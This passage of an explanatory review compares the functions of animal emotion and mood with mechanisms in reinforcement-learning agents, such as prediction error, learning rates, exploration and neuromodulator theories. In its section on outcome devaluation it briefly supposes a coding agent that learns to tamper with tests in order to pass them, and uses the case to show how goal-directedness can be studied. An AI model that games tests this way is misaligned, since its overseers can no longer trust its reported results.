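# The functional roles of animal affect and their counterparts in learning agents

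## Affect, reinforcement learning, and what counts as a counterpart

Affect includes emotions, moods, pleasure and displeasure. These states are felt, at least in people, and they also have effects. A frightened animal learns, explores and works differently than it does when calm. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, with a number called the reward as its measure of success. Developers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and now use it to train language models too. Some of its mechanisms resemble those that neuroscientists attribute to affect. How far the resemblance goes depends on which function of affect one considers, and an animal that has just lost an expected meal shows several of those functions at once.

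In 1928 the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory published two experiments in which animals found worse food than they expected. Monkeys that expected a banana but found lettuce, which they would ordinarily eat, rejected it and turned aggressive towards the experimenter. Rats used to wet cereal refused sunflower seeds. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the century of research that followed. For some seconds or minutes after the loss, an animal often responds more vigorously. If that fails, it looks for alternatives, and if it finds none, it either gives up or turns to another goal. Surprise can also speed up later learning, as in the rat experiments discussed in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*.

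*Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* recounts a 1928 study in which rats switched from a better reward to seeds ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than a control group that had only ever received seeds. Many researchers, though not all, take this overshoot as a sign of an unpleasant emotional state. Whatever the state should be called, the animal learns faster, tries other places and behaves differently for a while. Which of these changes have a corresponding mechanism in a learning program?

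### What affect covers

Psychologists commonly describe affect along two dimensions. Valence is how positive or negative a state is, and arousal is how activated or alert the animal is. Fear is negative and high in arousal, sadness is negative and low, and calm is positive and low. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) notes that this scheme has trouble separating anger from disgust. Rival theories start from a list of basic emotions (anywhere from 2 to 18) or from the judgements that trigger an emotion. The two dimensions are a more convenient starting point for a comparison with programs because each is a quantity.

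An emotion is brief and is about something specific, such as a missing banana. A mood changes slowly and sums up many recent events without being about any one of them.

To identify affect in animals that cannot report it, Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, define a reward as anything an animal will work to get and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. Affective states are the states that rewards and punishers, their absence or their predictors produce. An experimenter can apply this definition to a rat or a bee without settling what either feels. But the definition is far too broad for software. A program trained on reward "works for" reward by construction, so every such program would be affective by definition. A comparison between animals and programs therefore has to consider each function of affect separately.

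A comparison of animals and learning agents has to separate what affect does from how it feels. Paul and Mendl hold that affective states need not be conscious to perform their functions in an animal. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, uses the term functional valence for states that play the causal role of pleasant and unpleasant states, whether or not anyone experiences them. Whether language models have any such states is disputed. In Williams's example, a cool-headed chess player can follow how well a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure. A mechanism that tracks value is therefore poor evidence of feeling in a person or a program.

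Affect may serve five functions that matter here. It may help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier states or actions should be strengthened or weakened after a later outcome. It may set the learning rate, so that an animal revises its expectations quickly when the world has changed and slowly when it has merely had bad luck. It may shift the balance between exploiting a known source of food and exploring for another. It may also increase effort and track how well things are going over time.

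### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning program, usually called an agent, is always in some situation, called a state. In each state it takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of a state is the total expected reward from there onward, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones.

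Take a simulated rat whose estimate for the left arm of a maze stands at 0.5. It goes left and finds food worth 1. The reward prediction error is what it got minus what it expected, here 0.5. One good meal may be luck, so the agent moves its estimate by only a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)
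= 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55

If the arm is empty on the next visit, the error is −0.55 and the estimate drops to 0.495. With a learning rate of 0.5, the same two visits would have raised the estimate to 0.75 and then lowered it to 0.375. A high learning rate makes the estimate respond quickly to real changes, but also to noise.

Food is often several steps away from the choice that led to it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Moerland and colleagues set out, deals with this by letting the next state's value stand in for rewards still to come:

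Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, α is the learning rate, r the reward, γ the discount on later rewards, and the "max" term the value of the best action available in the next state s′. A corridor that never contains food gains value once the room it leads to has some. Over repeated runs the credit moves backward from the food to the early turns. (Many neuroscientists think the brain's dopamine signal carries an error of this kind.)

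The agent also needs to try options it does not currently rate highest. A common rule is to choose at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's estimated value. A number called the inverse temperature sets how strongly the rule favours the better options. If the agent values left at 0.55 and right at 0.35, it goes left 88 per cent of the time at an inverse temperature of 10, and 55 per cent of the time at an inverse temperature of 1. Designers can also encourage exploration with intrinsic motivation, which is extra reward that the agent generates for itself from novelty, surprise or learning progress.

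Other agents keep no such table of values and adjust the policy directly. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly works this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward is often one grade for the whole answer. Before each update, the training program commonly subtracts an expected reward, called the value baseline, from the actual reward. If a model's answers to a question receive an average reward of 0.6 and one answer receives 1, the update strengthens that answer in proportion to the difference, 0.4. This difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in the same state.

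When the simulated rat meets the same disappointment as the real rats, its estimate for the left arm falls. With the inverse temperature still at 10, the fall from 0.55 to 0.495 cuts its visits to the left arm from 88 to 81 per cent, so ordinary value learning already produces a modest search for alternatives. The basic algorithm thus reproduces the disappointment, but it leaves out most of what the animal does in response. The learning rate stays at 0.1 however large the surprise. The inverse temperature does not change either, so the agent becomes no readier to sample options in general. It cannot act more vigorously, because every action has the same strength. And if the left arm now always holds a smaller meal, the estimate sinks towards the new level from above and never passes below it, whereas the rats of 1928 dropped below animals that had known only seeds.

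### Three questions for a proposed counterpart

A designer can add the missing mechanisms to a learning agent, but a mechanism should be called "frustration" or "mood" only if it meets three criteria. It should respond to the same quantity as the affective state, it should change the same thing in learning or choice, and removing it should have the same effect as removing or blocking the state in an animal.

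A mechanism can pass one test and fail another. Many training programs lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule, which changes the right thing in response to the wrong quantity, because the schedule depends on elapsed time rather than surprise. In rats, the relevant quantity seems to be surprise in either direction. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes neurons in the basolateral amygdala, part of a brain region long associated with emotion, that fire more when a reward is either better or worse than expected. A robot that computes its surprise perfectly but uses it only to change its facial expression fails in the opposite way. Moerland and colleagues, who found 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement-learning agents, count such social signals as one of two main uses of these models. The other is more efficient learning, and only that use is relevant to the five jobs.

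The removal question is a stricter test, because removing the part must cause a specific loss. In *Complementary contributions of basolateral amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex to value learning*, rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala no longer sped up their learning after a surprising change in reward, but they still adjusted to how variable they expected a reward to be. So an agent with a true counterpart should still learn after that part is removed, and lose only the faster learning that follows a surprising change in reward.

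Even in animals, the results of removing a brain region can mislead. Lesions of a neighbouring area, the central nucleus of the amygdala, reverse the effect of surprise on learning. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* explains the reversal by a competition between two interpretations of surprise. A surprise may mean that the world has changed, so the animal should learn faster, or that the outcome was due to chance, so it should learn more slowly. An animal that can no longer detect change attributes every surprise to chance. If that is right, an experimenter who deletes one part of an agent also observes the remaining parts compensating for the loss.

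A fair test also needs something to compare the altered agent with. Scheutz's *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* sets out a programme for this, beginning with twelve roles that affect might play, including alarm, action selection, learning, goal management, attention and control of memory. The programme assumes that these roles do not depend on the agent's bodily make-up. Scheutz argues that someone who thinks hormones are essential to affect can still accept it, because experimenters can copy the control process without reproducing affect itself. The experimenter defines a state by its function in a particular architecture, builds agents with and without it, and runs both on the same task while varying their parameters and surroundings.

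The score is performance divided by cost. Cost includes keeping a component in place, running its computations and carrying out operations on the architecture. Scheutz includes cost because affect may be good at producing adequate decisions with few resources. A chess program that searches thoroughly will beat one that picks moves by something like frustration, but a count of games won would not measure the computation the second program saves.

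Scheutz's model of mood is an example of such a component. It has two counters between 0 and 1, one for success and one for failure. Each failure raises the failure counter by a set fraction of its remaining distance to 1, each success does the same for the success counter, and both counters decay slowly. The agent multiplies the benefit it expects from an action by 1 + P² − N², where P is the success counter and N the failure counter. Take a robot in a noisy room that is deciding whether to ask for directions, and suppose that asking carries a penalty of 3 and has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10. In a neutral mood, the expected gain is 2. If each failure closes 30 per cent of the distance, the gain drops to 1.55 after one failure, 0.70 after two and −0.16 after three, when the robot stops asking. This is a sensible point to stop, and the robot reaches it without learning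 why nobody understands it. However, failures at unrelated tasks also make it stop sooner. Scheutz acknowledges this and describes the mechanism as a substitute for better information when that is missing.

The results of the programme, mostly from simulated creatures foraging for food, are mixed. Hunger-like and thirst-like control evolved readily, and so did fear-like avoidance, but anger-like approach did not. The benefits of simple route planning did not outweigh its drawbacks, especially once its processing overhead was counted. In contests over food, the best agents were ones Scheutz labels rational, which kept a tally of conflicts won and lost. They beat agents with fixed mood-like dispositions such as overall anxiety. But such a tally is similar to the pair of mood counters, so the result could equally be read as favouring mood. What the mechanism responds to and what it alters matter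 more here than its label. Scheutz also notes that most of these studies used a single combined figure for overhead, which leaves the overhead of the affective parts themselves rather uncertain.

### Where a counterpart can sit

Some proposed counterparts of affect, such as the value baseline and the learning-rate schedule, are part of the training algorithm and not the network. They shape the network during training but are absent when it runs, so testing them requires retraining the network without them.

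A counterpart of affect may be a module that a designer attaches to the agent. The system in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) keeps three numbers, for valence, arousal and dominance, outside the language model and updates them at each turn of a conversation. Such a module is easy to inspect or remove. The valence number comes from a sentiment score of the dialogue, so it responds to the tone of words, whereas an animal's affect responds to rewards and punishers. The paper makes no claim of psychological fidelity.

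A counterpart may also arise in the activity of the trained network without anyone having designed it. A researcher then has to find a pattern of activity that tracks the right quantity and intervene on it, either by ablation (zeroing it) or by steering (adding or subtracting it while the network runs). A mechanism in the training algorithm doesn't guarantee that the trained network has such a pattern. Williams observes that the reward in training is external to the model and changes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without the model needing to represent that reward.

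The difference matters most after a language model is released. Developers normally fix the weights at that point because, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) explains, benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, and a model that keeps changing loses that certification. *In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for a model to update its weights without altering the released file, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) is about agents that learn from feedback in use while their weights stay frozen. Usually, though, the weights aren't updated after release, so a signal that sets the learning rate has nothing to adjust.

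A model can still learn within its context, the text it has in front of it. A coding agent that sees the same test fail three times may change its approach for the rest of the session, then start the next session without that change. A counterpart of the animal's faster learning would have to be some activity that controls how strongly recent evidence affects the next choice. Williams allows that a model could learn to represent observed reward and use it to update its policy in context, but finds no evidence of this in a study of a maze-trained language model, where one might have hoped to find it. A running account of how things are going faces less of an obstacle, since activity alone could maintain it for the length of a session.

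### Goal-directed and reward-seeking behaviour

Removing a mechanism from an agent may change the kind of behaviour that produces its score without changing the score itself. Reward-seeking behaviour is choice or effort aimed at obtaining reward, whether or not the intended task gets done. Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value or stops depending on the action. The standard way to distinguish goal-directed action from habit is outcome devaluation, which makes the outcome worthless after training.

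Adams and Dickinson ran an early version in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then withdrew the lever and offered the pellets free. They injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever was returned, disconnected from the dispenser, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although no press had ever been followed by sickness. A year later, Adams found that devaluing the pellets sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect on rats that had made 500. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that disrupting the prefrontal cortex also makes behaviour look habitual, while disrupting the dopamine supply to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, makes it look goal-directed.

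Reinforcement learning can explain the difference. An agent that has stored "pressing is worth 0.55" will keep pressing after the pellets lose their value, because only further presses can correct the stored number. An agent that has learned "pressing brings a pellet" and looks up the pellet's current value will stop at once. Most psychologists accept an explanation like this for the rats, though a few have argued that simpler associative learning can produce the same result.

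The test also applies to machines. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for an agent trained by consequences. The experimenter can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. A coding agent, for example, might learn to tamper with tests in order to pass them. If it stops once told that passing no longer counts, the tampering was goal-directed, with the score as its goal. If it continues, training has produced something closer to the overtrained rat's lever-pressing, and correcting the agent's information about what is rewarded would do little to stop it.

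In practice, the result is harder to interpret. An agent may keep acting as before because it failed to connect news of the devaluation with its own actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent consistently fails, an observer may mistake limited capability for the absence of a goal. Devaluation tasks are also simple enough to solve in many ways, so *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* puts little weight on behaviour alone and bases its version of the experiment on interventions in the agent.

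## Theories of how brain signals assign credit, set learning speed and regulate exploration

To remove a counterpart of affect from an agent, an experimenter must know which quantity to look for. The formal theories that suggest candidates mostly concern neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of neurons release across large parts of the brain and that change how other neurons respond and learn. The four main ones are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) and acetylcholine. In the best-known theory, dopamine carries the error that an animal learns from, and the other three adjust settings, such as the learning rate, that a programmer would otherwise choose by hand in an artificial agent.

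In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) proposed treating emotion as the system that tunes learning. Earlier research on emotion had concentrated on emergency responses such as freezing and escape. Doya also suggested that many affective disorders result from learning systems running out of control. The paper is a short conference abstract that proposes research, and it does not pair each emotion with a chemical. The theories below mostly describe chemicals and learning settings, and relate to affect only indirectly.

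### How the error moves from the reward to the cue

The temporal-difference error is the bracketed part of the Q-learning rule, written for states rather than actions:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state the animal has left, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has entered. An improvement in prospects raises δ just as a reward does, so an animal that opens a door and sees a full bowl has a positive δ before it eats anything.

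Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then receives juice worth 1. γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the moment before it has a value of 0. On the first run every value is 0, and the only error comes with the juice and equals 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. That error raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second run the juice is half expected, so it produces an error of only 0.5, but the start of the wait now also produces an error, 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25. On the third run the light itself produces a positive error, 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

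| Run | Error at the light | Error at the start of the wait | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many runs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many runs, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Every row in which the juice arrives adds up to 1. The total surprise stays the same, but learning moves it earlier until it reaches the first event the monkey could not have foreseen.

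Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that brief ("phasic") changes in the firing of dopamine neurons carry the prediction error δ. They based this on recordings in which the neurons first responded to unexpected juice and later to the light that predicted it. When expected juice failed to come, the neurons fired below their normal rate. In the paper's simulation, cues appeared at time steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the error moved from step 60 to the earliest cue at step 10, and no error remained at step 20.

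Dopamine activity dips at the moment when expected juice fails to arrive, which requires the brain to track time. Schultz and colleagues assumed that each cue sets off a series of separate signals, one for every time step after it appears, each with its own adjustable weight. They conceded that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a stimulus in this way. The match between dopamine and prediction error is therefore better established for the direction of the response than for the mechanism behind its timing.

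The error δ reflects whether things go better or worse than expected more closely than it reflects pleasure. When a monkey fully expects juice, the juice produces no error, but the monkey still drinks it. The neurons broadcast δ widely as a single number, with no information about the kind of reward. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an agent learning from such a signal alone might come to approach food when it is thirsty.

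Dopamine also seemed unable to account for learning from punishment, since the recordings suggested that dopamine neurons carry information about rewards but little about aversive events. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) developed the idea that serotonin acts as dopamine's opponent, which would give negative valence its own signal.

### Carrying credit further back

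In the table, the light's value did not rise after the first delivery of juice, because each error corrects only the state just before it. With more states between the light and the juice, the light takes more deliveries to gain value. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) presents temporal-difference learning, eligibility traces and planning with a learned model as three methods of working out which action caused an outcome.

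An eligibility trace is a fading mark on each recently visited state. The mark starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, and each error then updates all marked states at once:

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

where e(s) is the current strength of the mark and α the learning rate. If the mark keeps 80 per cent of its strength per step, the first juice raises the value of the wait by 0.5 and that of the light by 0.4. This is simple, but it also credits a door that happened to slam just before the juice came. And it works poorly over long delays: after 20 steps the mark has about 1 per cent of its strength left.

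Replay avoids the fading. The agent stores its experiences and later repeats the same updates on them without taking another step in the world. Suppose it has walked through twenty rooms and found food after the last one. Eighteen of its twenty stored steps now have an error of zero, so replaying steps at random would mostly waste computation. Prioritised replay takes the steps with the largest errors first, starting near the food. As the value of each room rises, the step leading into that room acquires an error and gains priority. Credit can travel back to the first room after a single walk. The size of a surprise therefore determines which steps the agent replays, as well as how far it revises an estimate.

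Animals may have something similar. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, activity during rest traces routes the animal is not currently taking. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) lists several functions that researchers have associated with these sequences, including recall, planning and memory consolidation. Credit assignment by priority would be a more specific interpretation of them.

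An agent that plans, such as one that stops pressing a lever for food pellets once they lose their value, doesn't need to pass credit back to earlier actions. Doya notes that planning takes more complex computation but lets an agent adapt flexibly when goals change.

### Doya's mapping

In 1999 Doya assigned one quantity in the standard algorithm to each of the four neuromodulators, and a fuller version followed in 2002. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a course text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes the mapping and later findings that complicate it.

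| Chemical | Doya's 2002 proposal | Rival or later account |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | Its slow background level also reflects the cost of lost time |
| Serotonin | Discount on later rewards | Opponent of dopamine; monitor of recent errors that helps set the learning rate |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature | Signal that the surroundings have changed; slow and brief release do different things |
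| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Signal of known unreliability |

The course text still treats the dopamine entry as well supported. The reward lost through delay, in the first row, depends on the average rate of reward, which theories of mood also use.

Serotonin is proposed to set the discount factor, γ, which determines how patient an agent is. A reward of 1 that lies ten steps away is worth 0.35 when γ is 0.9 and 0.90 when γ is 0.99. If offered 0.5 immediately instead, an agent with the lower γ takes it, while one with the higher γ waits. But a γ close to 1 slows learning. If rewards average 1 per step, the value of a state is about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99, and the differences between successive value estimates are then much larger than the reward just received. OIST's rule of thumb is to set γ to 1 − 1/n if the goal is about n steps away.

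Experiments on waiting lend some support to this part of the mapping, but the same serotonin neurons also seem to matter when an animal has to switch its choices. In a 2021 model by Grossman, Bari and Cohen, these neurons instead track recent prediction errors, and the learning rate rises when those errors grow.

### Why uncertainty should speed up learning

Suppose an animal expects 10 berries from a bush and finds 15. How far should it raise its estimate? If it has visited the bush many times, not very far. If it has been away all winter, a good deal further. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts while noise blurs each observation, gives the best learning rate under those conditions, called the Kalman gain:

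gain = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Prior variance measures how unsure the animal is before it looks, and noise variance measures how much single visits vary by chance. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the gain is 0.2 and the new estimate is 11 berries. Raising the prior variance to 16 raises the gain to 0.8 and the estimate to 14. If the noise variance also rose to 64, the gain would fall back to 0.2. The animal should therefore learn faster when it is less sure about the bush and more slowly when single visits are noisier.

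Each observation also multiplies the variance of the estimate by (1 − gain). With a prior variance of 16 and a noise variance of 4, the first three gains are 0.80, 0.44 and 0.31, and the gain keeps shrinking if the bush's true yield never changes. If the yield drifts, the variance grows again between visits. The gain eventually settles at 0.2 if drift adds a variance of 0.2 per visit, and at 0.5 if it adds 2.

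The basic filter assumes that the agent already knows how fast the world drifts. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) removes that assumption by adding a second error-correcting rule that learns the speed of drift. When the estimate of the world's state shifts by more than the estimated speed predicts, the model raises the estimated speed, and with it the learning rate on the next trial.

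Psychologists had a simpler rule with a similar effect. In the Pearce-Hall model, surprising outcomes raise the learning rate and expected ones lower it, and surprise means the size of the error regardless of its sign. A common version is:

α ← η|δ| + (1 − η)α

where η sets how quickly the learning rate itself changes. With η at 0.3, an error of 0.8 in either direction takes a learning rate of 0.1 up to 0.31, and a perfectly predicted outcome then brings it down to 0.22. This is the pattern that the rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala had lost.

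If a bush's average yield is stable but its daily yield varies widely, errors stay large, so the Pearce-Hall learning rate stays high when it should be low. The Kalman gain doesn't have this problem. A learner can avoid it by distinguishing real change from noise. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* has the learner estimate both at once and set its learning rate by comparing them. People seem to do this only partly. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* finds that they adjust well to change but systematically mistake noise for it.

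In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) propose that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a cue, such as a weather forecast that is usually wrong one day in five. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the surroundings have changed and the old cue may no longer apply.

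Their model task shows several coloured arrows before a target appears on the left or right. One colour predicts the side, with a certain reliability, and the experimenter sometimes switches to another colour without warning. In the model, acetylcholine (ACh) stands for the estimated share of trials on which the current cue is wrong, and noradrenaline (NE) for the lack of confidence that it is still the right cue. The agent should conclude that the colour has changed when

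NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

If the cue is wrong on 1 per cent of trials, the threshold is about 0.02, and a single miss may be enough for the agent to abandon the cue. If it is wrong on 30 per cent of trials, the threshold is 0.375, and the agent attributes several misses to chance before abandoning the cue.

In this account, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both promote learning, but acetylcholine also makes the agent slower to decide that the world has changed. A single learning rate cannot represent both effects. Yu and Dayan simulated rats with noradrenaline 10 per cent above normal, and the rats adapted faster to a new rule in a maze. Yu and Dayan warn against concluding that more noradrenaline makes animals learn better. The simulated rats were more inclined to suspect a change, which helps when there has been one and can hurt otherwise.

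### Learning-rate schedules in engineering

One classic fixed schedule in engineering sets the learning rate to 1/t on trial t, which makes the estimate the average of all observations so far. The Kalman gain used in theories of the brain follows the same schedule if the agent starts with no knowledge and the world never changes.

Rules for setting the learning rate can give very different estimates when rewards change. If an agent receives a reward of 1 on each of 100 visits and the rewards then stop, a learning rate of 1/t, where t is the number of visits, still gives an estimate of 0.91 ten visits later. A constant rate of 0.2 gives 0.11. The Pearce-Hall rule would raise the learning rate at the first unrewarded visit, whereas the 1/t schedule continues to lower it. Doya (2008) suggests that in a changing environment the learning rate should depend on how long past experience is likely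 to remain valid.

Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, start from a different consideration, the cost of learning. For animals, fast learning takes energy and attention. Their agent is a neural network that earns its current performance P(t) at every moment and pays a cost of c times the square of its learning rate μ. It has until time T, and it wants the largest total. The best schedule turns out to be:

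μ(t) = √[ (P(T) − P(t)) / c ]

Under the best learning-rate schedule, current performance plus the current penalty for learning, cμ², stays constant. At the end of the episode, learning can no longer improve future performance, so the agent sets its learning rate, μ, to zero and the sum equals its final performance, P(T). At every earlier moment, the penalty must therefore equal the improvement still to come. With c at 5 and a final performance of 0.9, the learning rate is 0.4 when performance is 0.1, 0.2 when it is 0.7, and 0.1 when it is 0.85. While performance is on a plateau, the agent should keep its learning rate constant.

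In simulations, this "learn fast, rest later" pattern earned more in total than a constant learning rate or one that started low and rose. To follow it, the agent has to know in advance how good it will become. Njaradi and colleagues had it estimate this by comparing its progress so far with remembered learning episodes. The agent still did better than with the best constant rate when the estimate was off by up to 20 per cent, but it did worse when the error was much larger. The formula is exact only if the agent values later rewards as highly as immediate ones. With strong discounting, a two-layer network should start learning slowly, speed up and then slow down again.

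In this theory, the learning rate depends on how much improvement the agent still expects, not on uncertainty. Njaradi and colleagues compare that expectation to what psychologists call self-efficacy, a learner's belief in their own ability to succeed. The formula also suggests how an animal might respond to a disappointment. If its performance collapses but it still expects to recover, the gap between its current and expected performance widens and it should learn faster. If it then stops expecting to recover, the gap closes and it should stop trying. This interpretation goes beyond the theory's assumptions, since the rule was derived for a single task that doesn't change.

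### Arousal as gain

Softmax is the usual name for the exponential choice rule of the maze example:

p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where p(a) is the probability of action a, β is the inverse temperature and the sum runs over all available actions b. Only the difference between two values matters, so options worth 0.6 and 0.4 divide the choices just as 0.55 and 0.35 did: 55 per cent to the better one at an inverse temperature of 1, and 88 per cent at 10. At 0 the agent chooses evenly. Softmax is also the best policy for an agent that wants high reward but values variety in its choices for its own sake, with 1/β as the price it puts on variety.

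Doya's mapping assigned the inverse temperature to noradrenaline. Most of the brain's supply comes from the locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the brainstem with about 16,000 such neurons on each side in people. For a long time researchers associated it simply with arousal. Aston-Jones and Cohen (2005), in *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function*, replace that general idea with a specific effect on how strongly neurons respond to their input, their gain:

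activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain × input))

At a gain of 1, a unit with an input of 1 has an activation of 0.73 and a unit with an input of −1 has an activation of 0.27. At a gain of 3, the activations are 0.95 and 0.05, a much sharper contrast. The equation is the softmax rule for two options, where the input is the difference in value between the options and the gain is the inverse temperature.

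In Doya's mapping, more noradrenaline raises gain and makes choice less random. In Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory, this is true of short bursts of release. A burst comes just after the decision neurons have settled on an option, when the neurons representing that option are already the most active. Raising the gain throughout the network at that moment helps the decision reach the muscles quickly, before noise in the later stages can interfere.

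A lasting rise in the background level instead increases the response to every stimulus, including those unrelated to the task. A faint distraction with an input of 0.5 produces an activation of 0.62 at a gain of 1 and 0.82 at a gain of 3, which may be enough to trigger a response. The animal becomes distractible, does worse at its task and is more likely to come across something else worth doing. Aston-Jones and Cohen use this to explain the old finding that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal. In their explanation, a highly aroused animal performs badly at its current task because it has begun to look for another.

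A lasting fall in the task's usefulness should trigger the search. Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that two frontal regions, one evaluating rewards and the other costs, control the switch between the two patterns of release. Engineers use a cruder method called annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, in which the agent starts with a low inverse temperature that rises on a fixed schedule. Aston-Jones and Cohen object that the modeller sets these schedules and that they typically fail when a known source of reward runs out. An agent with adaptive gain would lower its inverse temperature again and resume exploring.

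In 2005 the theory's account of exploration was still informal. Its proponents had modeled the bursts, but had not yet shown in a model that a raised background level improves performance when better rewards are available elsewhere. They considered Yu and Dayan's unexpected uncertainty closely related to their own proposal. Yu and Dayan's framework also needed a separate account of the brief bursts, which *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts* (Dayan and Yu, 2005) set out to provide.

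### Random and directed exploration

Lowering the inverse temperature makes an agent explore by trying inferior options more often, including those it already knows well. It doesn't direct the agent towards the options it knows least about. This works in a maze with two arms, but if the food lies behind ten correct turns in a row, each between two options, an agent that chooses at random finds it on average once in 1,024 attempts.

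Intrinsic motivation directs exploration towards what the agent doesn't know. The simplest form is a novelty bonus, which the agent adds to the task's reward r when it enters a state s:

r′ = r + b / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits so far and b sets the size of the bonus. With b at 0.5, the first visit to a room adds 0.5 to the reward, the twenty-fifth adds 0.1 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Because the bonus is part of the reward, it enters the temporal-difference error and raises the values of earlier states, as any other reward would. A corridor that leads to unexplored rooms therefore becomes attractive, and the agent can head for those rooms over many steps. Setting all values too high at the start has a similar effect, because every untried option looks promising until the agent tries it.

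When an agent never sees exactly the same state twice, counting visits is of little use. Designers can then reward it for its failure to predict what comes next:

r′ = r + b × (predicted observation − actual observation)²

The bonus disappears as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, if they are predictable. A source of pure noise produces the bonus indefinitely, so the agent, like the Pearce-Hall learner, treats noise as something it can still learn.

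The two kinds of exploration also respond differently when an experimenter removes them. Raising the inverse temperature immediately makes the agent choose the options it values most more consistently, without changing its value estimates. Switching off a novelty bonus has no such immediate effect in an agent that stores values, because those values already include past bonuses. The agent will still be drawn towards rooms it once found new until further experience corrects the values.

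### Where chemicals and settings fail to line up

Doya's 2008 review tabulates studies of each chemical, and the results no longer fit an arrangement of one chemical per setting. It lists noradrenaline under exploration and unexpected change, but also under sensitivity to variable losses and the choice of delayed rewards. It lists serotonin under delay and switching, and dopamine under effort and delay. One setting can also involve several chemicals. Willingness to wait for a reward depends on at least serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, and Piray and Daw list acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin as possible carriers of the uncertainty that sets the learning rate.

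Some of this confusion may come from the biology, since one chemical can act differently at different receptors and in different brain regions. But some would remain even if each chemical controlled only one setting, because the settings affect each other's results. Suppose an agent with an inverse temperature of 1 chooses between two patches that yield rewards of 0.06 and 0.04 per step indefinitely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the patches are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent picks the better one 55 per cent of the time. With a γ of 0.99, they are worth 6 and 4, and it picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. In this task, a drug that only raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore have the same effect on choices as one that only raised the inverse temperature tenfold.

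A different task, in which the agent chooses between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 in ten steps, can separate the two. Here the change in γ reverses the agent's preference from the small reward to the large one. Changing the inverse temperature can make the agent choose its preferred option more or less consistently, but it cannot change which option the agent prefers as long as the inverse temperature stays positive.

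## Theories of mood as a running record of reward

Doya's mapping doesn't include mood. A learning rate controls how an animal uses new experience, whereas mood seems to depend on how recent experience has gone. Nettle and Bateson (2012) suggest that mood combines information about the recent state of the environment and the animal's physical condition, which helps the animal decide where to direct its effort. Theorists disagree about what the animal should keep a record of. After a meal, for example, it could record how large the meal was, how much larger it was than expected, whether meals have been improving, or how much better it was than what the animal would have had by choosing differently.

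### Four records of the same week

These four possibilities correspond to four update rules. Each one moves a running average a fraction η of the way towards the latest observation:

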